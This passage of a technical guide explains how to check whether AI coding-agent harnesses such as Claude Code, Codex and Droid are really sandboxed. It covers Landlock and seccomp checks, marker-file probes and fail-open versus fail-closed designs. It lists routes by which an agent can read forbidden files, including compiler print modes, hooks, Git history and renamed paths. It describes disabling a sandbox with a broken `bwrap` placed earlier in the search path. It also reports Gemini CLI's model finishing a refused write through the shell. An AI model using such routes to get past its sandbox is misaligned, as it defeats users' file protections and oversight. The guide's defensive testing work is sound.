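A check that flagged every mount from the host's disk would raise a false alarm for almost every Docker container, because Docker normally supplies a container's `/etc/hosts`, `/etc/hostname` and `/etc/resolv.conf` by mounting small files that it keeps on the host.

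The links in `/proc/self/ns` give an ID number for each of the process's namespaces. Two processes with the same `mnt` number share one list of mounts. If the numbers differ, the lists are separate, but a new mount namespace starts as a copy of the old one and may still contain all the host's files. Salaün, who maintains Landlock, warns that namespaces "are not designed for access-control". A process that shares all the host's namespaces may still be restricted, because Landlock works without them.

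### Seccomp and no-new-privileges

Seccomp is a kernel feature that filters the system calls a process may make. On the `Seccomp` line of the status file, 0 means it is off, 1 means only a few basic calls work, and 2 means at least one filter applies. `NoNewPrivs` is 1 if the process can't gain privileges by running a program such as `sudo`. In *proc*, the kernel change that added the `NoNewPrivs` line, Cook compares reading it to using the `Seccomp` line to check that a process is correctly confined.

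Neither line indicates much about access to Alice's files. A seccomp filter can inspect the numbers passed with a system call, but a file name is passed as a memory address, and the filter can't read the name stored there. It therefore can't allow access to Downloads while refusing access to Documents. Blocking new privileges doesn't protect files that the process can already open.

The sample output in Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_status(5)* has 0 on both lines, which is typical of an ordinary program. The same zeros would be a false alarm in a virtual machine that shares only one harmless folder with the host.

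However, `NoNewPrivs` can reveal a failed sandbox. A process can apply Landlock to itself only if it has no-new-privileges set or holds `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, a powerful capability that ordinary programs lack. If a harness running under Alice's account was supposed to restrict itself with Landlock, a `NoNewPrivs` value of 0 suggests that it didn't.

### Container markers and control sockets

Docker creates an empty file called `/.dockerenv` in its containers, and Podman, a similar program, creates `/run/.containerenv`. Some checks also search `/proc/1/cgroup` for the word "docker". These markers indicate that a process is running in a container, but they don't show which host folders are mounted there, so the process can still have access to host files. A process can also be in a container when no marker is found, because other container programs may not create these files and on newer systems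 the cgroup file often contains only `0::/`.

A check for control sockets looks for `/var/run/docker.sock` and tests whether the process's user or groups have permission to write to it. Even if the socket is missing, the process may still be able to reach Docker. Someone may have mounted the socket under another name, the `DOCKER_HOST` variable may point to a different one, or the process may have inherited an open connection, which would appear in `/proc/self/fd`. If the socket is present but the process lacks permission to use it, it may be a false alarm. The danger is also smaller if Docker is running in rootless mode, where the daemon has only an ordinary account's permissions.

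Landlock may not close this route. Before version 9, it could not block connections to sockets of this type. A draft threat model under review (Noack (2026), in *[PATCH v1] landlock*) also excludes anything a service does for a sandboxed process that is allowed to contact it. If the Docker daemon mounts the whole disk for such a process, the draft treats this as a confused deputy problem, not a flaw in Landlock.

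### macOS and Windows

Every Mac has `/usr/bin/sandbox-exec`, the command that applies a Seatbelt sandbox, so its presence doesn't show whether a particular process is sandboxed. Activity Monitor, Apple's program for viewing processes, has an optional column that shows this for each process. The column doesn't show the sandbox's rules, so a sandbox that blocks only the network looks the same as one that blocks the home directory. If the harness sandboxes each shell command separately, the column may show "No" for the harness even though those commands are sandboxed.

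macOS also has privacy permissions, which require an application to get the user's consent before it opens the Desktop, Documents or Downloads folders. For a harness in a terminal, the permission usually belongs to the terminal application. A user who doesn't find the harness in the list of programs with Full Disk Access may therefore be wrongly reassured if the terminal is there. The permissions also leave folders such as `~/.ssh` unprotected. In the other direction, the terminal's Full Disk Access overstates what a command can open when Seatbelt restricts it.

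On Windows, each process has an access token that records its user, groups, privileges and integrity level. The command `whoami /all` prints these. Programs with a low integrity level can't change most of the user's files, but by default they can still read them. Running without administrator rights doesn't protect the user's own files. A token can list the Administrators group without granting administrator rights, because Windows marks the group "deny only" when an administrator starts a program normally.

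### Available and in force

A restriction is available if the system could apply it, and in force if it currently limits a particular process. Startup checks often test only whether a restriction is available. The Landlock version query, which a program makes by calling `landlock_create_ruleset` with a special flag, is easy to misread. The meanings below come from the Linux kernel documentation and Linux man-pages' *landlock_create_ruleset(2)*.

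| Result | Meaning | Consequence for the process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or higher | The newest Landlock version the kernel supports | Landlock may or may not be restricting it |
| `ENOSYS` error | The kernel does not support Landlock | Landlock is not restricting it |
| `EOPNOTSUPP` error | The kernel includes Landlock, but it is disabled at boot | Landlock is not restricting it |

Either error rules out a Landlock sandbox, but no result can confirm one. The version number still helps in judging how much a sandbox could cover. Before version 3, Landlock could not prevent truncation, so a command without permission to write to Alice's diary could still empty it. No version yet restricts `chmod`, so a command that can't open the diary could change its permissions and let other accounts read it.

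The documentation describes no way for a process to query whether Landlock is restricting it. The call's only other query flag reports which Landlock faults the kernel has fixed. The lack of a status query is at least partly deliberate. Salaün (2023), in *[PATCH 0/1] process attribute support for Landlock*, argued that a sandboxed thread should not be able to check its status directly. He wanted programs to try to open what they need and handle a refusal, rather than change their behaviour because they had detected a sandbox.

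Salaün was responding to a proposal from a ChromiumOS developer who wanted to verify that system processes on users' devices were sandboxed as expected. A later version, Oloumi (2023), in *[PATCH v2] lsm*, would have added a file that read "none" for a process outside Landlock. When Oloumi posted an earlier version as enlightened (2023), Günther Noack pointed out that a yes-or-no answer was weak because Landlock policies can stack, so a "yes" might refer only to a trivial policy from a parent process and not to the policy being checked for.

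Noack also described an indirect test. The kernel allows 16 stacked policies, so a program can start a new thread and count how many more it can add. If it can add only 15, one was already in place. Noack called this a hack and hoped nobody would copy it. The count wouldn't show which files the existing policy protects.

An administrator can look for denied accesses in the audit log, although an empty log may only mean that no process attempted anything forbidden. By default, Landlock also omits the denials that matter most here, which come from shell commands that a harness starts after restricting itself. These appear only if the harness requested them. *Landlock LSM* (Salaün, 2026) says that tracepoints, which developers use to monitor the kernel, record all denials regardless of these settings.

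The harness has better evidence because it makes the call that applies the policy. According to Noack, if that call succeeds, the kernel guarantees the restrictions the program requested. A harness can record this result at startup, but it must also check which threads the policy covers. By default, the call restricts only the thread that makes it and any children that thread creates later, so other threads already running keep their access.

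### Testing published detection code

sandbox_core's *capabilities.rs*, part of a software library for sandboxing, contains a Landlock check with a mistake. The code correctly requests the version number and reports that Landlock is available if the call succeeds. If the call fails, it reports Landlock as missing only when the error is `ENOSYS`. Every other error counts as support, including `EOPNOTSUPP`.

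On a computer where Landlock is disabled, sandbox_core's summary would therefore contain the line "[ok] Landlock LSM". The kernel code quoted in *landlock*, a proposed patch, shows that the version query can return this error, because the kernel checks whether Landlock is running before it examines the flags. This can happen in an ordinary setup, because a kernel can include Landlock but leave it out of the list of security modules that start at boot. Counting only a result of 1 or higher as support would fix the mistake.

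The error does little harm if the program then tries to apply Landlock and stops when that fails, but it is more serious if someone takes the summary as proof of protection. sandbox_core also treats sandboxing without root as possible whenever seccomp is available, and a comment in the code calls Landlock and user namespaces "bonuses". Seccomp can't distinguish one folder from another, so a program that relied on this result could end up with no limits on individual folders.

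localgpt, an AI assistant that runs on the user's own device, makes the distinction even easier to miss. Its seccomp test searches the status file for the label `Seccomp:` and ignores the number after it, so a process with `Seccomp: 0` passes. On a Mac, the test is whether `sandbox-exec` exists. These tests are reasonable for choosing which sandbox to try, and localgpt's code describes its results as available capabilities. But its status command can print "Level: Full" without establishing that any process is restricted.

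### Bubblewrap on Ubuntu 24.04

Codex and Claude Code both use bubblewrap on Linux. The desktop edition of Ubuntu 24.04 includes bubblewrap's program, `bwrap`, by default, but system policy can prevent it from working.

Bubblewrap (`bwrap`) creates a user namespace so that it can isolate a command without root privileges. Attackers can use the capabilities inside such a namespace to exploit kernel flaws, so Ubuntu restricts those capabilities with AppArmor, a security system that sets rules for individual programs. According to the entry *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default* in Ubuntu's bug tracker, Launchpad, the developers planned no exemption for `bwrap`. The tool can start any program in a new user namespace, so malware could use it to avoid the restriction.

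*Ubuntu 24.04 and Bubblewrap* (2024) lists the resulting errors, including "setting up uid map: Permission denied". OpenAI warns that Codex may fail to create the namespace on Ubuntu 24.04 even after the user installs bubblewrap, and recommends loading an AppArmor profile that permits it. Codex displays a startup warning if `bwrap` is missing or if it can't create the namespace. A check that only looked for `bwrap` would miss the second problem, and with Claude Code's default settings, commands would then run without a sandbox.

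Reading the kernel's settings isn't reliable here either. sandbox_core reads two settings that control user namespaces, but not the AppArmor one, so it could report that namespaces are available on an affected computer. Also checking the AppArmor setting would cause a false alarm where an administrator has loaded the recommended profile, because that profile lets `bwrap` work while the general restriction stays on.

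Agentic, another software library, chooses a sandbox by operating system instead of looking for installed programs, so it won't rely on a copy of bubblewrap (`bwrap`) on a Mac, where the program would provide no meaningful isolation. But this method can't distinguish an Ubuntu computer that blocks bubblewrap from one that allows it.

A more reliable check runs a harmless command through bubblewrap with the same options as the harness. Creating an empty namespace isn't enough, since Creationline's *[AppArmor] Ubuntu 23.10以降では非特権ユーザーのuser namespace作成に制限がある*, a company blog post, reports that this succeeded on Ubuntu 24.04 but becoming root inside the namespace failed. The check must also use the same copy of `bwrap` as the harness, because Launchpad's *Comment 112 for bug 2046844* explains that an AppArmor profile requires the program to be at a fixed location. Codex uses the first copy it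 finds in the user's search path, which may not be the one the profile covers. A successful run shows only that bubblewrap can work, and the harness must still use it for the model's commands.

### Reading one container's output

Suppose Alice runs a harness in a standard Docker container on her Linux laptop, and a startup check inside the container collects these results. The last two lines are simplified from the mount table.

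```
Uid:              0  0  0  0
uid_map:          0  0  4294967295
CapEff:           00000000a80425fb
NoNewPrivs:       0
Seccomp:          2
Landlock version: 7
/.dockerenv:      found
docker.sock:      not found
mount at /            overlay             read-write
mount at /workspace   from /home/alice    read-write
```

The Docker marker and the overlay filesystem at `/` indicate a container. An overlay combines the container's original files with a separate layer that holds changes, so editing `/etc` inside the container doesn't alter the laptop's `/etc`. A seccomp filter is active, and the check found no Docker socket at the usual path. A check based only on these results would probably pass the container.

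The last line shows that `/workspace` is Alice's real home directory, not a copy, and that the container can write to it. If a command deletes `/workspace/Documents`, the documents disappear from the laptop.

File permissions won't prevent this. The `uid_map` line maps every user ID to itself, so user 0 in the container is also user 0 on the host. The last hexadecimal digit of `CapEff` is `b`, or 8 + 2 + 1. The 2 means the process can override file permissions, including those on private SSH keys that only Alice may read.

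Landlock version 7 shows only what the kernel supports, not whether a policy is active. The process could not have applied Landlock to itself in its current state, because `NoNewPrivs` is 0 and `CapEff` doesn't include `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`. A more privileged parent process could have applied a policy first, though there is no reason to expect that in a standard Docker container. Trying to open a file in `/workspace` would show whether access to it is blocked.

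Searching the mount table for `/home` would find the problem on this laptop but could miss it on another. The table gives the source folder's path within its own filesystem, so if `/home` were on a separate partition, the source would be `/alice`. The check therefore has to identify the disk as well as the path. If Alice had mounted only `/home/alice/shop`, only the source folder would differ in the output.

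## Testing access by attempting it

The direct way to find out whether Alice's container can open the files under `/workspace` is to run a command there that opens one. This kind of test, called a probe, attempts a file operation and records whether it succeeded. Permission bits, mounts, Landlock policies and the harness's rules all affect the result, so the person running the probe doesn't need to know which of them applies. But the result covers only the file, operation and route that the probe tried.

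### Asking whether access is allowed

The Linux system call `access` checks whether a program may read or write a file without opening it, but its result can differ from what happens when the program opens the file. The call checks permissions for the process's real user ID, while opening a file uses the effective one, and the two differ in programs that run with another account's rights. The Linux kernel documentation also lists `access` among the calls that Landlock doesn't control. In a process confined by Landlock, `access` can therefore report that a file is readable when opening it would fail.

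A harness's rules and its sandbox differ in the same way. Codex has a command for testing each, according to *Codex CLI Security Testing Tools* (2026). `codex execpolicy check` checks a sample command against the execution rules, while `codex sandbox` runs a real command under the sandbox policy. The rules might allow `touch ~/notes.txt`, but only running it would show whether the kernel lets it create the file.

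Some checks sound like access tests but do not attempt any access. LatticeFlow's *Execution Sandbox (Claude Managed Agent)* describes an evaluation of whether an agent's root privileges and file access stay inside its sandbox. The evaluation fetches the environment's configuration from Anthropic. If the environment is in Anthropic's cloud, it gives full marks based on Anthropic's guarantee. If the customer hosts the environment, it stops with an error, because LatticeFlow considers isolation there impossible to verify without a penetration test.

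### Planting marker files

A marker is a harmless file that exists only for the test. Suppose Alice wants the model to work in `/home/alice/shop` and to have no access to the rest of her home directory. She, or a launch script running under her account, can test that limit as follows:

1. Before the harness starts, create several markers inside the project and several outside it, for example in `~/Documents`. Put a different random string in each, and save a list of their full paths where the model can't change it.
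2. Start the harness with its usual settings.
3. Inside the project, read one marker, change another, delete a third and create a new file. All of these must succeed.
4. Attempt the same operations outside the project, where they should fail.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 through every route the model has: the file tools, the shell and each tool server.
6. From an ordinary terminal, compare the markers with the saved list.
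7. Delete the remaining markers and any files the probe created.

The markers must exist before the harness starts because some sandboxes can grant access only to existing paths. OpenParallax's *Linux*, which documents an AI agent's Landlock sandbox, explains that a file created after the sandbox starts is usable only if it is in a folder the sandbox already allows. If a marker were created too late, an operation that must succeed could fail for that reason alone.

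The random strings guard against mistaking a container's file for the host's. A container can have its own file at the same path as one on the host, so a read counts only if it returns the right string. A write counts only if the marker changes on the host, so a successful edit to `/etc` in Alice's container wouldn't count. Li and colleagues judged their experiments by inspecting the container's files and processes instead of trusting what the tools printed. During their tests, one tool printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had refused to run.

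A marker also has to resemble the files it represents. If Alice's SSH keys are readable only by her, the marker beside them needs the same permission bits, or a tool running under another account could read the marker but not the keys. Even then, a marker can't test a rule that names a single file, such as `~/.ssh/id_rsa`. The shell command `: < ~/.ssh/id_rsa` tests such a rule by opening the real key without reading any of it. The equivalent test for writing uses `: >>`, which opens an existing file for appending and leaves it unchanged, whereas `: >` would empty it.

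In the August 2026 accident, a test's cleanup step deleted a developer's home directory. Step 7 should therefore delete each marker by its exact name, without wildcards or commands that delete folders.

### Distinguishing a tight sandbox from a broken test

If the probe misspells a path or crashes before it starts, every operation fails, which looks the same as perfect protection. The operations that must succeed distinguish the two cases.

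| Inside the project | Outside the project | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed | Fail | The limit held for these operations on this route |
| Succeed | Succeed | The model can reach files it shouldn't |
| Fail | Fail | The test is broken or the sandbox is too strict to work in |
| Fail | Succeed | The harness is probably using the wrong folder or settings |

OpenParallax's *Canary Probe Verification* describes a startup test whose official result lacks this control. After applying its sandbox, the agent attempts several forbidden operations and labels each one `blocked`, `failed` (the sandbox didn't stop it) or `skipped`. If at least one probe ran and none failed, the overall status is `sandboxed` and the agent marks the sandbox as verified.

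On Linux, the probe tries to read `/etc/shadow`, which holds password hashes. An ordinary account normally can't read that file, so the attempt would count as blocked even without a sandbox. The other Linux probes try to write to `/tmp` and start a new process, which ordinary accounts can do. Without a sandbox, OpenParallax would therefore probably report `partial` protection for Alice when there was none. The result would be meaningful if the probe instead tried to read a marker that her account can normally read.

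The Windows version is weaker still. It skips the file probes because Job Objects, the Windows feature it relies on, don't restrict file access. It only tests whether the agent can start another process. Under OpenParallax's formula, blocking that one operation is enough for a verified status of `sandboxed`, even though the agent can open any file its account can.

OpenParallax does include a sample program with an operation that must succeed. After the probes, the program reads a permitted file and labels an error there "unexpected". That read doesn't affect the verified status. Adding it to the formula for that status, and requiring that at least one file probe has run, would fix most of these problems.

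The probe should also record its own faults separately from refusals. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) requires this of probes that test code written by AI agents. Each probe logs the exact input, the returned value or error, and any side effects, and it reports failures in its own setup under a separate heading. In a file access test, "Permission denied" is evidence of a restriction, while "No such file or directory" may mean that the path is wrong or that the sandbox hides the file.

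### Running the probe where the tools run

A probe run in the wrong process can give a correct result that doesn't apply to the process being checked. In OpenParallax, an Engine process starts a separate Agent process. On Linux, according to OpenParallax, the Engine can't apply Landlock to the Agent from outside, so the Agent restricts itself when it starts. A probe in the Engine would test an unrestricted process, and so would a probe that ran in the Agent before the Agent restricted itself.

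To test what a model's shell commands can access, the probe has to be a shell command that the harness starts the same way as the model's, with the same account, mounts, working folder and sandbox options. Running it from Alice's own terminal would show only what Alice can do. `codex sandbox` comes closer, but its result applies to a session only if that session uses the same policy.

Changing a process's working folder doesn't confine it to that folder. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, describes a case in which an agent had to rename some data files and was given a program that secretly created junk files in the real workspace. In one attempt, the agent tested the program on copies in a temporary folder. The copies looked correct, but ten junk files had appeared in the workspace, where the agent hadn't looked. In another attempt, the agent used `chroot`, which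 gives a program a different root directory. The junk files then appeared inside the test area, and the agent rejected the program.

### Testing each route

A refusal through one tool is little evidence that the others will be refused, because different mechanisms restrict them. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) demonstrates this with an exercise. The reader puts a made-up secret in `.env`, denies the Read tool access to the file, and has Claude try to read it with that tool and then with a script, first with the sandbox off and then with it on. The script should fail only when the sandbox is on. The reader also searches the saved conversation for the secret to check whether it reached the model.

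Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, describes a harder case at the University of Iowa. Roy's coding agent worked on software for simulating fluids, some of whose files contained unpublished or licensed models. The compiler had to read those files, but the agent was not supposed to see them. Roy listed 15 ways for the agent to read a protected file and worked out which ones the permission rules and the sandbox would stop:

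| Mechanism that stops the read | Routes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | `cat`; a program that converts the file to another encoding |
| Sandbox only | 7 | A Python one-liner; a symbolic link |
| Permission rules only | 1 | The built-in file tool |
| Neither | 5 | An MCP server; a hook; a build recipe; the compiler's print mode; Git history |

By then the list of forbidden commands had 586 rules. It still allowed `gfortran -E`, which makes the compiler print a file's contents, because the agent needed the compiler for its work.

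The table is more useful as a list of routes to test than as proof that five are open. Roy tried only two, both of which the harness blocked, and classified the rest from the documentation, the rules and the behaviour of the shell. Testing the Git route requires a marker in the repository's history, so Alice would need to commit one first.

Joshi (2026) notes in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* that a sandbox rule on macOS or Linux may apply to a path instead of the file itself. A command that can move a login file from a forbidden folder into a writable cache can then read it under its new name. For each forbidden path, Joshi recommends trying to read it, rename it, rename its parent folder, move another file into it, create something there, and make links and a socket. Joshi developed this list while building a harness called Crewroom, which failed a related requirement to hide login files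 from shell commands and all built-in file tools in every mode.

Alice shouldn't try all of that on her real `~/.ssh`, because a successful rename would break her SSH connections until she reversed it. She can create a decoy folder, add it to the forbidden paths and test that instead to see how the sandbox enforces such a rule. She can then use a marker in the real folder to check whether the rule is in place there.

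Tests through the file tools are also complicated by the fact that the model normally makes the tool calls. It may decline, or it may switch to another tool, as Gemini CLI's model did when it completed a refused write through the shell. In another of Li and colleagues' experiments, Claude Code's model did not try to contact an internal machine in any of five runs. It would have been wrong to count those runs as blocked, because a shell command could reach the machine. The tester therefore has to record which tool made each attempt, or replace the model with a script that issues fixed calls.

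The tester checks a tool server by calling the server's own tools. If a server searches notes, searching for a marker's random string would show whether it reads the folder that contains the marker. An approval prompt should count as a separate result from success or refusal, because the outcome depends on the user's answer.

### ControlPlane's sandbox-probe

ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe*, a research project from a security consultancy, automates part of this work. The command `sandbox-probe run` performs a series of tasks that probe the limits of its sandbox, then reports which resources on the machine it could access. A user can run it directly in a container or ask a coding agent to run it. The second method tests the agent's shell, but its file tools and tool servers have to be tested separately.

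The `--tasksets` option selects groups of tasks, as in `--tasksets baseline,ps`. One baseline task searches the filesystem for Unix sockets, the type Docker's daemon uses. The search can take a long time when the sandbox exposes many files, which is also when the result matters most. The `--fast` option skips large folders unlikely to contain anything interesting, such as `node_modules`, where JavaScript projects keep their libraries. ControlPlane warns that the report may then miss sockets in those folders.

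The tool prints its report as well as trying to save it as `report.json`, so a user can still read the results if the sandbox blocks writing. The tool doesn't protect against an agent that alters the printed report. ControlPlane says it runs the tool regularly to track changes in agents' security, and links to changelog reports. The announcement shows an example from Gemini CLI with its container sandbox on, but doesn't compare products.

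### Factory's isolation check

Factory's coding agent, Droid, has a built-in startup check. According to Factory's *Sandbox*, the feature is in beta and off by default. Its `whole-process` mode runs all of Droid in an operating-system sandbox, and Droid won't start if an "isolation check" fails. Factory doesn't specify which operations the check attempts, so a pass is hard to interpret without separate tests.

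In the default `per-command` mode, the operating system confines only shell commands and hooks. Droid's own code checks requests from the file tools and tool servers against the same rules and blocks tools whose actions it can't check. A marker test is especially useful in this mode because it can reveal whether those separate checks agree. Droid's default rules allow reading everywhere but writing only in the current folder, so every route should be able to read a marker in `~/Documents` and none should be able to change it. If Alice expected the sandbox to keep her documents private, the successful read would show her that she needed another rule.

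### How many paths to test

Suppose that 1% of the sensitive paths on a computer are wrongly reachable and a check tests paths chosen at random. Each test has a 99% chance of missing the problem. If *p* is the share of paths that are exposed and *n* is the number tested, then:

**Chance of missing every exposed path = (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

With 100 paths, this is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. With 300 paths it falls to about 5%.

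These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows *p* before the test and exposed files are rarely scattered at random. A mistake usually exposes a particular folder, for example when someone starts Docker's `sbx run` in the wrong directory. One marker in that directory would reveal the exposure, and testing 300 more files there would add little.

Random sampling is worst at finding a small folder with valuable contents. If Alice has 200,000 files and a stray mount exposes only the four in `~/.ssh`, then trying to open 300 files at random has a 99.4% chance of missing all four. Planting one marker file in that folder and trying to read it would reveal the mount.

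It is better to choose paths by category, with at least one for each kind of file and each likely mistake:

| Category | Where to test | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | `~/.ssh`, `~/.aws` | A missing or misspelt read rule |
| Personal files | `~/Documents` | A mount of the whole home directory |
| Harness settings | `~/.claude` | A model that can loosen its own limits |
| Files that run later | `.git/hooks` in the project | Unprotected hooks |
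| Other disks | A second partition or network drive | A mount that a search for `/home` would miss |
| Links | A link in the project that leads to an outside marker | A tool that checks a path without following links |
| Control sockets | `/var/run/docker.sock` | Access through a service outside the sandbox |

Each host folder listed in the mount table should also have its own marker. A marker in `.git/hooks` needs a name that Git doesn't recognise as a hook, so that Git never runs it. Sockets need a different test, such as a harmless request for the Docker daemon's version number.

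This approach depends on someone thinking of the right categories. Testing a few random paths as well can catch an exposure that nobody anticipated, if the exposure covers a large share of the disk.

### Delays, alarms and real data

Shell probes are fast enough to run at every launch. Joshi measured a sandbox's overhead at tens of milliseconds per command, plus about 14 milliseconds with a long list of rules. At 50 milliseconds each, 30 separate commands would add 1.5 seconds, but a single script that made all 30 attempts would incur the overhead only once. Tests that need the model to call a tool take longer because each requires at least one query to the model. A team might reserve these tests for new versions and changed settings.

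Probes can also set off security alarms. An unfamiliar program that opens SSH keys and searches for control sockets behaves much like malware, so a company's security team should know the probe's name and schedule beforehand. The team shouldn't exempt the probe from monitoring altogether, because an attacker could use the exemption too.

In an interactive session, a probe can change the access it is meant to measure. When Droid's sandbox blocks a file on its read deny list, it shows a prompt that includes the option "Remove from deny list". A user who chose that option to get through the test would delete the rule being tested. Droid's non-interactive mode avoids this by refusing such requests automatically. On a Mac, a probe that opens the Documents folder from a terminal may trigger a request for the user's consent, and granting it can give later programs in that terminal the same access.

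The most serious risk of testing on real files is that the test succeeds. Roy didn't try the other 13 routes on the protected files because a successful read would have put their contents in a conversation that left the machine, which was the disclosure the rules were meant to prevent. A successful deletion could be just as harmful. With markers, the worst result is a lost test file or a leaked random string.

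## What to do when a check fails

Suppose Alice's startup check finds that bubblewrap can't create a namespace on her Ubuntu laptop, so the sandbox she turned on won't start. Her harness can fail open, by continuing without the sandbox, or fail closed, by refusing to run whatever the sandbox was supposed to cover. The same choice arises when a check crashes or gives an unclear result, because it hasn't confirmed that the sandbox works.

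When a check fails, the harness can continue without telling the user, continue with a warning, withdraw the tools that depend on the sandbox, ask the user what to do, or refuse to start. Withdrawing tools helps only if the remaining ones can't do the same job. Turning off the file tools but leaving an unsandboxed shell achieves little, as OpenClaw's audit warns, because the shell can change the same files.

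### How current products respond

The table places five products on this scale. ZeroClaw, the only new one, is an agent program that people can run as a background service.

| Response | Product and setting |
|---|---|
| Continue with little or no notice | ZeroClaw, when it selects a sandbox automatically and finds none |
| Warn and continue | Claude Code by default, as of May 2026 |
| Start, but block the affected commands | Droid in `per-command` mode; apparently Codex; Claude Code with `failIfUnavailable`, if the sandbox fails after the startup check |
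| Ask the user to run the command | A coding agent discussed on Google's developer forum |
| Refuse to start | Droid in `whole-process` mode; Claude Code with `failIfUnavailable`, if the startup check fails |

In May, Anthropic said that Claude Code shows a warning when the sandbox can't start, then runs commands unsandboxed. By October, Anthropic's documentation described the same fallback but no longer mentioned a warning, so users shouldn't count on seeing one. The `/sandbox` panel lists missing packages, but users have to open it to see them.

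With `failIfUnavailable` set to true, Claude Code exits with an error if the platform doesn't support the sandbox or a required package is missing. If the sandbox passes that check but fails to initialise, the session continues and Claude Code refuses each sandboxed command. As an exception, sessions in environments Anthropic hosts can still start, with a warning and without the user's sandbox rules for files. Those sessions should have no access to the user's own disk anyway.

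The setting probably doesn't catch a partial failure. On Linux, a seccomp filter stops sandboxed commands from connecting to local sockets, including the Docker daemon's, but Anthropic treats this filter as optional. Without it, the rest of the sandbox still starts, and commands can connect to those sockets.

If `bwrap` is missing, Codex first tries its bundled helper program, but the helper also needs a user namespace. Beyond the startup warning, OpenAI doesn't specify what happens to commands if the helper can't create one. OpenClaw, which can run Codex inside its own containers, reports that shell commands can then fail before the shell starts. This suggests that Codex blocks commands instead of running them unprotected, although the evidence comes from one setup. Cursor seems to have done the same for the user whose hooks folder it couldn't mount.

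According to Factory, Droid fails closed in both sandbox modes. It refuses to start in `whole-process` mode, and in the default `per-command` mode it blocks any command or hook it can't isolate. Neither mode helps people who haven't turned on the sandbox.

ZeroClaw's *Sandboxing* says that on Linux the program tries Landlock, bubblewrap, Firejail (another sandboxing program) and Docker, in that order. If none is available, it uses `none`, which gives tools the full privileges of the account ZeroClaw runs under. The documentation calls `none` "Loud, obvious, intentional." That description is accurate when a user chose `none`, but not when they asked for the best available sandbox and got nothing. ZeroClaw logs which options it tried, but someone has to read the log to notice that there is no sandbox.

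Even successfully substituting one sandbox for another can weaken ZeroClaw's protection. Bubblewrap can block network access, while ZeroClaw's Landlock sandbox restricts only files. If a kernel upgrade makes Landlock available, ZeroClaw could therefore switch to it and lose the network restrictions while keeping the file restrictions.

### The case for continuing

Failing open lets people work on machines that can't run the sandbox. Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows, so it exits at startup there if `failIfUnavailable` is on. A company that sets this policy through Anthropic's servers applies it to all its users, including those on Windows. Anthropic suggests sending the policy only to Macs and Linux computers, or moving Windows users to WSL2 or a container. Both options take work that a small team may not have time for.

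Users who are blocked also look for workarounds. In *Linux sandbox*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users describe a coding agent whose sandbox fails to start, so the agent asks them to run each command by hand. One user asks whether there is a supported way to disable the sandbox and whether installing an older version would be safe. Another, on Ubuntu 24.04, traces the problem to the agent's sandboxed security mode.

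These workarounds can leave files less protected than a temporary warning would. A command that Alice pastes into her own terminal runs with all her permissions and no sandbox, and an older version may lack security fixes. A few forum posts don't show how often people do this, but the posts are consistent with the 41 reports of badly fitting sandboxes that Zhong and colleagues collected.

Failing open doesn't always remove every protection. Claude Code's sandbox auto-approval applies only to commands that run inside the sandbox. If the sandbox fails, the ordinary permission prompts should return, which might alert Alice to the problem. In the mode that bypasses permissions, she wouldn't get that warning.

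### The case for refusing

Failing open is dangerous mainly because a missing package can remove a boundary without anyone noticing. Alice might reinstall Linux, restore her settings and forget to install bubblewrap. The sandbox would still be on in her settings, but commands it used to block would now succeed, so she would have less reason to investigate.

She might also take risks, such as letting the model run without approval prompts, because she believes the sandbox is working. A sandbox that fails unnoticed could then be worse than none, since without one she would probably have kept the prompts on.

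Failing open also helps anyone who can cause the failure. Claude Code finds `bwrap` through the user's search path unless a managed setting fixes its location. A malicious program might disable the sandbox for the next session by putting a broken copy of `bwrap` earlier in the path. If Claude Code failed closed, the broken copy would only stop Alice from working, and she would notice.

### A worked example

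This example uses invented numbers to compare the cost of running without the sandbox with the cost of refusing to start. Suppose a session without the sandbox has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $20,000 loss that the sandbox would have prevented. Each unprotected session then has an expected cost of $2. Suppose also that a refusal to start interrupts Alice's work at a cost of $30. The example leaves out the cost of repairing the sandbox because she has to repair it eventually in either case.

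If Alice sees a warning and repairs the sandbox before her next session, failing open costs $2 and failing closed costs $30. If she misses the warning, the cost of failing open grows with every session, reaching $30 after 15 sessions and $200 after 100.

A refusal might also lead her to turn the sandbox off for good. Let *N* be the number of unprotected sessions before someone notices the failure, *q* the chance that a refusal makes the user disable the sandbox, and *M* the number of unprotected sessions that follow if she does:

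**Cost of failing open = *N* × $2**

**Cost of failing closed = $30 + *q* × *M* × $2**

The table assumes that *M* is 500.

| Sessions before anyone notices (*N*) | Chance of disabling the sandbox (*q*) | Failing open | Failing closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | $2 | $30 |
| 100 | 0% | $200 | $30 |
| 100 | 10% | $200 | $130 |
| 100 | 20% | $200 | $230 |

When a failure goes unnoticed for 100 sessions, refusing is cheaper as long as fewer than 17% of users respond by disabling the sandbox.

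Developers can reduce *N* with a warning that stays on the screen, but one that scrolls past may not help. They can reduce both *q* and the $30 with a refusal message that names the missing package and gives the command to install it.

The size of the loss depends on the computer. In a disposable container with no host folders mounted, failing open puts few of the user's files at risk. If a laptop holds the only copy of someone's family photos, $20,000 may be too low an estimate. Using an expected cost also means counting a small chance of disaster as a small, regular expense. This is reasonable for a company with thousands of laptops, but less so for the one person who loses everything.

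### When nobody is watching

A warning does little good during an overnight run, because nobody reads it until morning, if at all, and nobody can stop a bad command partway through. If that raises the chance of a loss to 1 in 1,000, each unprotected run has an expected cost of $20. If a refusal still costs $30 and nobody disables the sandbox, failing open costs more in total from the second run onwards.

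Asking a person doesn't work any better, since the run may wait all night for an answer. Droid's non-interactive command, `droid exec`, denies sandbox violations automatically, and the model reports the denial in its output. Claude Code's `denyInsteadOfPrompting` setting serves the same purpose. If the setting is on in auto mode, where a classifier model reviews actions, the turn ends after 20 blocked or refused calls in a row, and a non-interactive run reports an error. A session can still stop to ask whether the user trusts the project folder or approves its MCP servers, so someone has to answer those questions before leaving the run unattended.

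The choice of permission mode also matters more when a job runs unattended. Claude Code's bypass mode allows a blocked command to be retried outside the sandbox, but its `dontAsk` mode does not. The job can continue in either mode.

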